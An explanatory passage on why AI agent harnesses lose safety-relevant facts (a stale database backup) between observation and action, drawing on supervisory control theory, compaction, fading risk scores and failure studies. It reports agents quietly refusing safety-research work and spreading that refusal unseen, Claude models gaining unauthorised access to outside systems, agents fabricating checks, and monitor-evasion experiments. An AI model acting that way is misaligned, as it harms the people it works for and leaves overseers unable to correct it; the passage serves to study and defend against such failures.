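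Zamir and Moses do find a limit on how uneven the beliefs can be. If φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the component acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its belief in φ is at least 1 − ε. For a 99% rule, ε is 0.1, so the scheduler must have a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. This guarantee is fairly weak, but the paper also shows that it can't be strengthened in the natural way, by requiring the belief to reach 0.99 in some minimum share of cases. A system can satisfy the rule even if that share is arbitrarily small, because the belief can be just below 0.99 in nearly all the other cases.

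### When the action is already running

Suppose the scheduler dispatches the deletion of `orders` at 10:00:00. At 10:00:05 the backup tool reports that the last backup is nine days old, and at 10:00:20 the database server finishes the deletion. For fifteen seconds the scheduler has the information that shows the deletion breaks the rule, but the server offers no way to stop it.

Control engineers have a theory of what a component in this position can enforce. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system as a source of events, such as a packet arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor follows the events so far and determines which ones may happen next. It can disable controllable events but must allow uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, whenever they are possible.

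Let *L* be the set of all physically possible histories, each a sequence of events, and let *S* be the set of histories that the designer permits. *S* is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it:

if *w* is in *S*, *u* is an uncontrollable event and *wu* is in *L*, then *wu* is in *S*

Here *wu* is the history *w* followed by the event *u*. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor that observes every event can restrict the system to exactly the histories in a non-empty set *S* if and only if *S* is controllable and contains every earlier stage of each of its histories.

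The deletion involves four events. The scheduler controls only `dispatch`. It can't control `fresh` or `stale`, the backup tool's two possible reports, or `complete`, the end of the deletion. We assume that each run brings one accurate report, which may arrive before or after dispatch. The company wants no history to contain both `stale` and `complete`.

This specification permits the history `dispatch`, `stale`, because nothing has yet gone wrong. But `complete` can follow and the scheduler cannot prevent it, so the specification is not controllable. To find a version that the scheduler can enforce, we work backwards:

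1. The history `dispatch`, `stale` has to go, because `complete` may follow it.
2. The history `dispatch` has to go as well, because `stale` may follow it and the scheduler cannot prevent a report from arriving.
3. After `stale`, the scheduler has to disable `dispatch`.
4. After `fresh`, it can safely allow `dispatch`, because no `stale` report can follow.

The scheduler must therefore wait for a `fresh` report before it dispatches the deletion. Moses's principle implies the same requirement if we count dispatch as the action, but the calculation also shows why the scheduler needs the report by then. Dispatch is the last event the scheduler can disable before the loss, so knowledge that arrives later can't help enforce the rule.

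Ramadge and Wonham prove that every specification has a single largest controllable part, which permits as much as possible without breaking the original rules. It may be empty, in which case no supervisor can keep the system within the rules. They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, where the supervisor can shut any door except one. The animals must never be in the same room and must always be able to get back to where they started. In the solution, either animal may leave its starting room, but as soon as one does, the supervisor shuts the other in.

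Another option is to change the harness so that it first hides the database from users and permanently erases it a week later, dispatching each step separately. If a `stale` report arrived during that week, the scheduler could still withhold the erasure. A command to cancel a running deletion is less dependable, since the deletion may finish before the command takes effect. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a history of the field, uses "supervisor" for something that disables events, whereas a controller conventionally forces them. Cancelling a running deletion means forcing an event, and it works only if the server guarantees that the command takes effect in time.

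### When the scheduler cannot observe everything

So far we have assumed that the supervisor receives every event, but usually it cannot observe some of them, such as the failure of a backup job on another machine. Two histories look the same to the supervisor if deleting the unobservable events from both leaves the same sequence. Schmidt writes in a lecture handout on the theory that histories with the same observation require the same control action.

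Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) deals with this case. A specification *S* is observable if look-alike histories never call for different treatment:

if *w* and *w*′ are in *S* and look alike, and a controllable event *c* is possible after both, then *wc* and *w*′*c* are either both in *S* or both outside it

Wonham and colleagues report the main result, that a supervisor with partial observation can enforce a controllable specification if and only if the specification is also observable. In the original backup code, the scheduler observes only "check completes" in both the history "backup succeeds, check completes" and the history "backup fails, check completes". The company permits deletion after the first history and forbids it after the second, so its specification is not observable.

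This is close to Moses's argument about indistinguishable points, but the requirement is stronger. A scheduler that never deletes anything satisfies Moses's principle, because it never acts without knowing the condition. To enforce a specification in full, the supervisor must also allow every permitted deletion, so it must be able to tell permitted deletions from forbidden ones.

With partial observation, there may no longer be a single least restrictive solution. Suppose an administrator can switch off the nightly backups of `orders` without the scheduler observing it, and deletion is safe only if the backups are on. The company could remove the administrator's permission and let the scheduler delete, or keep the permission and forbid the deletion. Either arrangement is safe, but the company can't allow both actions, because the scheduler would have to delete only when the backups are on,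 and it can't tell whether they are. The theory gives no basis for choosing between the two arrangements. Wonham and colleagues add that even when a useful observable specification exists, constructing a supervisor for it can take more than polynomial time, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP.

### Several supervisors with partial knowledge

A harness may have several checks, each with its own view of the system. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) brought the logic of knowledge into supervisory control to analyse what each of several supervisors knows. It suggests that when separate supervisors cannot solve a problem, this analysis can guide the designer in adding communication between them. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) argues that the earlier work described what supervisors must know for a problem to be solvable, but connected that knowledge only loosely to their actions.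 In the newer paper's version, each line of the solvability condition corresponds to a decision a supervisor must take.

They apply it to systems where supervisors can give conditional answers, and the backup example shows why these are useful. Suppose again that some databases have a 24-hour limit and others a 30-day limit. One check reads only the backup's age, and another reads only the limit. A fusion rule, a fixed way of combining their answers, determines whether the deletion goes ahead.

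| Age of the backup | Age check's answer | Limit is 24 hours: "block, unless the other check is sure it is safe" | Limit is 30 days: "allow, unless the other check is sure it is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | "Safe" | Delete | Delete |
| 9 days | "Don't know" | Block | Delete |
| 33 days | "Unsafe" | Block | Block |

These answers give the right result in all six cases, although neither check has both numbers. No fusion rule could do this if the age check answered only yes or no. At least two of the three ages would then share an answer, and the fusion rule would have to treat them alike, but each age needs a different pattern of results. Ritsuka and Rudie point out that a supervisor that answers "don't know" may still have some information. At nine days, the age check can establish that the backup is over the shorter limit and under the longer one, but not which limit applies.

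The age check needs a different answer for any two ages that call for different results under any of the limits, so the number of answers grows with the number of cases. In a harness with many different limits, it is simpler to send the age itself to the component that holds the limit and let that component compare the two before dispatch.

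## Where is a fact lost between observation and decision?

A fact passes through several pieces of software between a tool's output and the scheduler, and any of them can drop it. In the backup example, the fact was lost inside one short function, between the line that logged 216 and the line that returned `True`. Larger harnesses have many more places where this can happen. Shah and Kathrotia call each movement of information between an agent's stores a transfer. A transfer can lose a fact by omitting it when rewriting content, or by restoring an earlier state incompletely. Other facts are never transferred, because the code discards them as soon as it has them.

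### Discarded results

Programmers often discard a result by accident, in code like this:

```
for db in databases:
    try:
        age = backup_age(db)
    except Timeout:
        pass                      # carry on with the next line
    dispatch("delete_database", db)
```

When the backup tool times out, it raises an error. The `except` line catches it, `pass` ignores it, and the loop deletes the database. The code also ignores the age when the tool does answer. A programmer might sensibly write `pass` so that one slow reply doesn't stop a job that covers hundreds of databases. That would do little harm in a job that only prints a report, but here it means the code treats "unknown" as "allowed". The fix is to give "unknown" its own value and to delete only when the value is "fresh". If the harness instead passes an empty result to a language model, the model may invent an answer.

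A single setting can discard results on a much larger scale. One example came to light with Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that label a conversation as dangerous or harmless, to catch requests for help with biological weapons. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a flag meant for internal use stopped the system from blocking these conversations and logging the classifiers' alerts. The flag was active for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, the classifier did not run on this traffic at all. In both accounts, no alert reached a reviewer.

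Anthropic later ran another model over the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 exchanges, of which 757 came from the company's staff and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get past the safeguards. Clubic reports that staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, apart from a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The gap seems to have done little damage. But Anthropic could recompute the missing alerts only because it had kept the conversations, and nobody can recompute a discarded backup age once the database and its backup records are gone.

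For those eleven months, having no alerts looked the same as having no dangerous conversations. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping the log running when someone switches off the blocking, and regularly testing the system with an example that should raise an alert. If the example raises no alert, the operators have found the fault without waiting for a real case.

### Logs that no deciding component reads

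*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also describes a case in which the decisive fact was in writing the whole time. In a safety experiment, several Claude agents sharing one notebook had to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model trained on it behave badly. They submitted datasets to an automated scoring program, and the researchers followed the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

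One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread.

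The entry reached some components, since it changed what the other agents did, but it did not reach the scoring program, which received only datasets. Refined versions of old techniques evidently scored well enough that the change was not visible in the scores. The researchers could have opened the notebook at any time, but nothing prompted them to, much as a scheduler may have permission to read a log file but no code that opens it.

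In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi guesses that this was a failure of process, perhaps combined with one of trust. He doubts that anyone should want a model to accept such a request without hesitation, and he thinks a model that refuses should be free to do so openly. The agents' motives matter less to the control flow than where they could record a refusal. Neither commentary mentions a way for an agent to report one to the program that ran the experiment. A field such as `status = "declined"`, with a rule that pauses the job and alerts a researcher, would have shortened the three days to seconds. It would work only if the agents filled it in, and the commentary notes that the problem would be much harder to find if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

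Evaluation transcripts are another log that people tend to read only when they have a reason to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found them in July 2026 in a review of transcripts that it began after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest case occurred in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic detected it.

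### Messages with the wrong recipient or in the wrong form

Suppose the company's backup monitor emails the storage team whenever a backup is more than 24 hours old. The storage team was the right recipient while it carried out all deletions. When the company later gives an agent permission to delete databases, nobody thinks to change the mailing list. The email still reaches the storage team, but they read it on Monday morning, after the agent has deleted `orders`.

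A fact can also be lost between agents. One worker finds that the backup of `orders` is stale and reports this to the orchestrator. A second worker runs its own loop, with its own permission to delete. The orchestrator now has the information that rules out the deletion, but it doesn't dispatch the second worker's tool calls. Either the fact must reach the second worker's scheduler, or the orchestrator must take over dispatching deletions.

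A message can also reach the right component in a form that its code cannot use. Here a sub-agent reports in ordinary sentences, and the scheduler looks for a word:

```
report = ask_subagent("Check the backup of orders")
if "failed" in report:
    dispatch("alert_operator", "orders")
else:
    dispatch("delete_database", "orders")
```

If the report is "The most recent good backup is nine days old", the code doesn't find the word "failed" and deletes the database. If the report is "No backup has failed this week", the code finds the word and raises an alarm over a healthy backup. The programmer could add more words to look for, but a language model can phrase the same fact in too many ways to list.

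Storing facts as prose causes trouble even when a language model reads them. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to store values and recall them in later steps. Some agents kept the values as free text and others in a key-value store, which labels each value. With the same rule for discarding old entries, the key-value store raised accuracy by 25.9 to 33.0 percentage points in all four models tested.

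With a message such as `{"db": "orders", "backup_age_hours": 216}`, the scheduler doesn't have to guess, because code can compare the number with 24. Having code copy the number from the tool's output is safest, since a sub-agent that reads the output and fills in the field can still write 21.6 instead of 216.

### What a sub-agent's summary leaves out

Designers use sub-agents partly to keep detail out of the orchestrator's context, so a sub-agent is supposed to omit some of what it reads. Suppose the orchestrator asks one to check that the backup system works for twelve databases the company wants to retire. The sub-agent reads forty pages of status output, which show that the `orders` backup is 216 hours old, and replies that the system is reachable and responds normally for all twelve. The reply is true and answers the question, but it leaves out the age of every backup.

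How much would the summary have to contain? Mehrotra and colleagues give a way to calculate a minimum. They treat two histories as equivalent if every request that could come later calls for the same response after either of them. If the possible histories fall into *N* groups of this kind, the later steps need at least

log₂ *N* bits

of information about the past. They call this minimum the Execution Information Requirement. It rests on the same idea of distinguishable states as *Kᵢ*, applied to everything the agent still has to do.

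In one example, an agent has explored a software bug and now only has to name the file to edit and the type of value to return. Six different explorations lead to four different answers, so two bits are enough to specify the answer, whatever else the agent found.

If the orchestrator applies a 24-hour limit and decides immediately, each of the twelve databases is either fresh or stale. A summary needs at least twelve bits to distinguish the 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations. The sub-agent's sentence is the same for every combination, so it provides none of those bits. If the orchestrator might apply either a 24-hour or a 30-day limit, each backup falls into one of three age ranges (up to 24 hours, between the limits, or over 30 days), and the minimum rises to 12 × log₂ 3, or about 19 bits. If the deletion might happen tomorrow, the summary would need the time of each backup, because a backup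 that is fresh today may be stale by then.

Nineteen bits take up little text, but the sub-agent could not tell which nineteen mattered because nobody had given it the deletion rule. The orchestrator can include the rule in the request, or ask for one named field per database and reject any reply that lacks a field.

Asking the same question again is less useful. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments with deliberately injected failures in which blind retries repeated the original error and faults spread more widely as chains of agents grew longer. Even if each of three agents independently passed on a given fact 90% of the time, it would get through all three only about 73% of the time.

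### Facts that arrive after dispatch

Many model interfaces let a model request several tool calls in one turn, and a harness may run them in parallel to save time. Suppose the model requests `backup_status("orders")` and `delete_database("orders")` in the same turn, and the harness dispatches both at once. When the status call returns 216 four seconds later, the database server is already deleting the database.

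The harness then adds both results to the context, with the status first because the model requested it first. The model wrote the deletion request before the status result existed, but a reader of the transcript could easily conclude that the agent checked the backup, learned that it was stale and deleted the database anyway. Only the dispatch and return times would show the actual order, and agents' records often lack them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

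A scheduler can prevent this loss without assessing the backup. It can block a deletion requested in the same turn as the check it depends on. The model then has to request the deletion again after the result arrives.

Batching delays facts in a similar way. If the scheduler reads new warnings only at the start of each batch of 50 deletions, it won't read a warning that arrives just after the first dispatch until the other 49 have been dispatched too. Reading the warnings before every dispatch takes 50 reads instead of one, but that is much less work than restoring a database.

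### Compaction, resets and rollbacks

A fact can also reach the right component in time but disappear before the component needs it. Suppose a user tells the agent to stop deleting databases until the legal department has replied, but to carry on with the inventory. Two hours of tool output follow. The context fills up, and the harness replaces it with a summary that lists fourteen databases as retired, six as remaining and `orders` as next. The summary is accurate, but it covers only what most of the text was about and omits the user's one-line instruction.

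*The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives a hypothetical example outside software. A man tells a chatbot that he has a gambling problem and then talks to it about sport for four hours. By the time he asks for betting tips, several rounds of compaction have removed his disclosure but kept the talk about sport.

Measurements suggest that such losses are common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on the ConPACT suite in which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. Agents usually performed worse with compaction than without it. A separate pass that extracted the constraints and pinned them (copied them unchanged into each new context) preserved most of them.

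Shah and Kathrotia suspect that the rewriting does more damage than the shortening. As evidence, they cite tests on a well-known set of software repairs, where replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less. But those tests counted repaired bugs, and an agent can repair a bug while changing something the user asked it to leave alone. Placeholders do let the model see that something was removed, and the harness can reload it.

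A summary may give no sign that it has replaced earlier text. Waites set the compaction threshold in his own harness to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction. The summarising model reduced 3,404 tokens (words or parts of words) to 541. When he asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it answered no. It described the summary in its context accurately, but explained it as a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. When the harness added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. This was one conversation, but the cause applies to any model whose harness replaces its context without notifying it. A counter shows the model that text has been removed, but not which text.

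Waites's harness stops accepting input before it copies the agent's context, and resumes only after the agent has acknowledged the new context. If it kept accepting input, copied the context at 11:00:00 and replaced it with a summary twenty seconds later, a message that arrived at 11:00:10, such as the user's stop instruction, would be lost.

It is hard to tell how much such gaps harm an agent's later work, because the long tasks that require the most memory tend to be difficult in other ways too. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks in which every step was easy and they controlled which earlier results were available. In one task, an agent alternately stores a value and recalls an earlier one. The harness cleared the context at every step and supplied only the four most recent results, although the task could ask for any of eight. At steps where the required result was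 missing, they compared adding that exact result, adding an irrelevant value of the same length, and adding nothing. They repeated the comparison on a task in which each step asks for the larger of two earlier results.

| Added to the context | Accuracy when recalling a value | Accuracy when choosing the larger of two |
|---|---|---|
| The missing result | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | 11.3% | 64.2% |
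| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% | 71.4% |

The first row shows that the models could do the work and lacked only the information. The second task is closer to the backup code, which also works as long as the backups happen to be fresh. An agent with a missing value still gave the right answer about two times in three, because the missing value often did not change which number was larger.

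More storage alone didn't solve the problem. In a task that required sums of results from the last sixteen steps, Mehrotra and colleagues gave the harness room for all sixteen. When it kept exactly those sixteen, accuracy was 93.4%. When it instead discarded the least recently used result, a common rule in computer memory, accuracy fell to 41.0%. Restoring the discarded results brought accuracy back to 93.4%. That rule is a poor fit for safety instructions, which an agent may read once at the start and not need until hours later.

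A missing input can also cause errors at later steps. One 64-step run had 19 errors at steps with missing inputs and another 26 at steps that calculated correctly from earlier wrong answers. Letting the model choose which earlier results to read back helped. It recovered the missing value in 69 of 88 trials, each time with the fewest possible reads, but stopped too early in the other 19.

The evidence from real software tasks is weaker. Across 4,987 repair attempts, rereading of the relevant files declined as the distance from the earlier reading grew, and the decline was somewhat steeper in failed attempts. But in 3,592 runs of one coding agent, Mehrotra and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the amount of information a task required and failure after adjusting for length and difficulty. The experiments establish that missing information causes errors when a step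 depends on it, but how many failures this explains in everyday work remains uncertain.

Resets remove more than compaction does, and they often remove the safety records first. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety Does Not Compose* that common safeguards for agents keep their risk state for only one run of a task and reset it when the next run starts. The list of remaining work carries over. An agent warned about `orders` on Monday may therefore find `orders` on its list on Tuesday without the warning.

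A rollback returns the agent to a saved state, usually after a failed step. Suppose the harness saves its state at 10:00, receives a warning about the backup at 10:05 and makes a faulty edit at 10:10. Restoring the 10:00 state removes both the edit and the warning. The rollback changes only the agent's records, so the backup is still as old as it was. Shah and Kathrotia also point out that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or a request already sent, so an agent can lose the record of an action whose effects remain. Warnings seem to belong in Shah and Kathrotia's separate store for approvals and audit records, which a rollback does not change.

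### Warnings that fade

Some harnesses are designed to forget. They combine warnings into a risk score, block dangerous actions while the score is high and let it decay so that one old warning doesn't hold up the work for ever. If *rₜ* is the weight of any new warning in round *t*, a typical rule for the score *sₜ* is

*sₜ* = max(*rₜ*, 0.8 × *sₜ*₋₁)

Suppose the monitor reports the stale backup once, with a weight of 1, and the scheduler blocks deletions while the score is at least 0.5.

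| Rounds since the warning | Score | Deletion of `orders` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | Blocked |
| 1 | 0.800 | Blocked |
| 2 | 0.640 | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.512 | Blocked |
| 4 | 0.410 | Allowed |

After four rounds, the scheduler allows the deletion. Nobody has made a new backup, and the old one is now even older.

Different settings change only when the block ends. For a warning of weight *w*, a multiplier γ and a threshold θ, it ends at the first round *n* for which *w*γⁿ < θ. Making the warning ten times as heavy extends the block from four rounds to fourteen, and raising the multiplier to 0.99 instead extends it to 69. Wu and colleagues prove that the length of the block does not grow with the length of the run, so an agent that works for thousands of rounds will spend nearly all of them without the warning.

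The score stays high if the monitor repeats its warning in every round. It decays if the monitor reports only changes or crashes after its first report. Decay is reasonable for evidence that loses its relevance, such as a slow reply from a network that has since recovered, but not for evidence of a stale backup, which does not become fresh with time.

The remedy is a latch, a stored warning that stays set until an explicit, authorised step clears it. In the version by Wu and colleagues, the multiplier changes from 0.8 to 1 once the agent has broken a rule that code can check, so the score stops decaying for the rest of the session. A high score alone does not trigger the change, because ordinary high-impact work or a reviewing model's uncertainty could then hamper all later rounds. They designed the latch against attackers who wait for the score to fall, but without it a warning fades with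 age by the same arithmetic even when there is no attacker.

For the backup, a latch can be as simple as setting `stale["orders"] = True` and testing it before each deletion. But after an administrator makes a new backup, the latch keeps blocking deletion until someone clears it, and if nobody has the authority or the tools to do so, `orders` can never be retired. False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor wrongly sets a latch in 1% of rounds, the chance that it has done so at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Operators who regularly clear false latches may start clearing them without checking.

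Code can sometimes clear the latch, for example when the backup tool reports a successful backup more recent than the warning. The agent should not be able to clear it by stating that the problem is solved, since the block would then be only as reliable as the model. A separate latch for each database limits the damage from a false alarm. Each latch has to survive compaction, resets and rollbacks, or it will be lost along with the warning that set it.

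### Auditing the path of a fact

A team can look for these losses before an accident by listing each fact that a safety rule depends on. For each fact, the team notes which component records it, where it is stored, which component reads it, which branch of the code uses it and when it can last change the outcome. The audit below covers the deletion agent, extended with a monitor whose warnings fade, a chat window and a group of workers that share a notebook.

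| Fact | Writer | Store | Reader | Branch | Latest useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup tool returned an error | Tool client | Return value of `check_backup` | Deletion loop | `else`, which alerts the operator | Dispatch of the deletion |
| The last good backup is nine days old | `check_backup` | Log | None | None | Dispatch of the deletion |
| The monitor has issued a warning | Monitor | Fading score | Deletion loop | Block while the score is at least 0.5 | Dispatch of the deletion, in any later round |
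| The user has told the agent to stop | Chat window | Context | Model, until compaction | None | Dispatch of the next deletion |
| A worker has declined part of its task | Worker | Shared notebook | Other workers | None | Assignment of the next task |

Only the tool error has a complete path. The monitor's warning has an entry in every column, but its store keeps the warning for only four rounds, and the deletion may come in the tenth. The auditor therefore has to check whether each store keeps a fact until the last round in which it could affect a decision.

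Pinning the user's instruction keeps it in front of the model, but the "Branch" column remains empty because the scheduler would still release a deletion if the model requested one. A stop button would complete the row if it set a variable that the scheduler tests before every dispatch. Empty "Branch" entries are probably very common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that agents load at the start, which found that 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

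The table records what the team believes about its code, so each row needs a test. The earlier comparison of an old and a fresh backup can serve as that test if the team looks at which actions the scheduler dispatches in each run. The team can then repeat both runs with the status reply delayed, with a restart between the check and the deletion, and with a rollback. Setting the compaction threshold to zero, as Waites did, forces a summary at the worst moment without hours of waiting.

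Tracing a loss after an accident is much harder. Shah and Kathrotia cite a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems in which the best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. They propose that the harness write a record at every transfer, with a timestamp, the source of the content, and identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the text) for the input and output. An investigator could then look for the last record that still contains the backup's age. They tested a prototype on 240 runs with planted faults, and its records revealed causes that ordinary logs of tool calls had missed. Because they planted the faults themselves, the test is weaker evidence of how useful the records would be for a kind of loss that nobody had anticipated.

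## How often do agents fail with the decisive evidence in hand?

A fact can reach the model's context and still not change what the agent does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for Alex to reply. Two observations it received showed the mistake, but for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting.

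### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to measure how common such failures are. They took 88 runs from a public collection called Who&When and seven from another, MAD. Who&When holds 184 failures on question-answering tasks. Of these, 58 are from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent, and 126 are from teams that a system called CaptainAgent assembles for each task. The sample includes 29 of the Magentic-One runs and 59 of the CaptainAgent runs.

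Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form covering where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it before the run failed, and what the agents did with that evidence. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed.

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
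| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Not broken down in the paper | 1 |

In 32 of the 68 runs, the decisive evidence was already available when the error first occurred. Some agents acknowledged the evidence, including a verifier that noted the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Most of the errors began with the agents' own choices. In 40 of the 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, an agent made up a fact or a lookup result, or claimed a check it had never performed, and in ten it misread or dropped an observation. In the Who&When runs, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, so the agents did most of their work after it.

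In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. In 17 of these, the agent that had made the error or its orchestrator raised the flag. In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", with no effect. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

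These figures cover only failed runs, so they exclude runs in which an agent read contradicting evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The study therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. It shows only that most of these failures were not caused by a lack of evidence.

The annotation is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether human readers would agree with Claude. They could compare its answers only with the existing human labels in Who&When, which mark the decisive mistake in each run. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 52 of 88 runs and after it in 11. The start of an error and the decisive mistake can be at different steps, since an early error may cause harm only later. The study has no comparable check on the evidence counts, and a reader who knows that a run failed may spot contradictions more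 easily than an agent would have.

All the tasks were questions or programming jobs in sandboxes, and no run changed a shared or outside system. The collections date from 2025, so current models might do better.

### Which controls would have reached these failures?

For each run, Claude also listed the controls that would have observed the error and could have acted on the affected state, and picked the most direct one.

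| Control | Would have reached the failure | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task terms and scope fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rules for detecting stalls and ending the run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
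| Policy checks during the run | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of information flows | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Recording the source of every fact was the most common direct remedy because so many errors were made-up claims, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked.

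Claude listed checkpoints as a control in only one run. In a separate field, it judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. The two figures probably differ because a checkpoint can't detect an error, so something else has to trigger the restore. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

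These figures are all judgements about what would have happened, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The figure for independent judges seems especially likely to be too high, because a judge that receives the evidence may overlook it as the agents did. In 44 of the 95 runs, a verifier had approved something wrong.

### Answers that no agent gave

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator. The rejection crashed the control loop, and the experiment's script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

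A fixed text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26 runs with the crash, the script printed such an answer. Because the search was fixed, this result doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

The rejected call returned an error, and the code carried on as if the run had ended normally. This had the same effect as the `except` line that ignored a timeout and deleted the database. It also misled the people who labelled the runs. In 21 of the 25 cases, they blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer.

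The crashes also complicate the main result, because some of the agents that crashed might have used the contradicting evidence if their runs had continued. About 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the sample crashed, and 90% of the 29 contained such evidence.

### When the agent does not notice

An agent can waste decisive evidence in three ways. It may not notice the evidence, notice it but not act on it, or act on it but keep the false belief it contradicts. Each needs a different fix, but a benchmark that records only success or failure can't show which one occurred.

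In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from what happened next. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services, such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking. Some of the 1,920 runs had no fault, and Kraishan planned one fault for each of the others. In some of these, the tool returned an explicit error because it had timed out, disappeared or changed a parameter name. In the rest, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

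Another model then labeled whether the agent treated the result as a problem in its next message. The model was not told which runs contained a fault, and its labels matched a human reader's in 86% of the 92 cases both labeled.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The three kinds of explicit error gave almost identical rates, although the errors required different responses. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of a result. Agents also reported problems in about a quarter of the cases where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may have little to do with the wrong value.

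In some of this experiment's misses, the agent did not have the decisive evidence. A share price that is 20% too low may contradict nothing in the agent's context, whereas a fuel level above the tank's capacity contradicts something the agent can read elsewhere.

The nine-day-old backup resembles a quiet failure, because the status call succeeds and returns a well-formed number. The model would probably be more likely to react if the tool returned an error for any backup over the limit. Asking the model to be careful may help less. When Kraishan added a prompt instruction telling two Claude models to check every tool result, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one wording and one model family.

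*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered a wider range of the agent's inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work and the descriptions of the tools. For each input, it removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unaltered and once with each kind of change. Every altered task could still be completed in a valid way.

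On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, which uses ordinary software applications, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4%. Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

Xu and colleagues then read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered one. In 27, the agent never suggested in its reasoning or messages that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining case, it stated a problem, concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work. The audit covers only failures by the model whose performance fell most on APEX-Agents, so the share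 of unnoticed problems may be lower elsewhere.

A smaller result agrees with Kraishan's. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, replacing a tool's description with a false one reduced success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool reduced it by 5.3. The false description caused no error message. Each group had only 19 cases, and the tasks differed between the groups, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

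### When the agent notices and carries on

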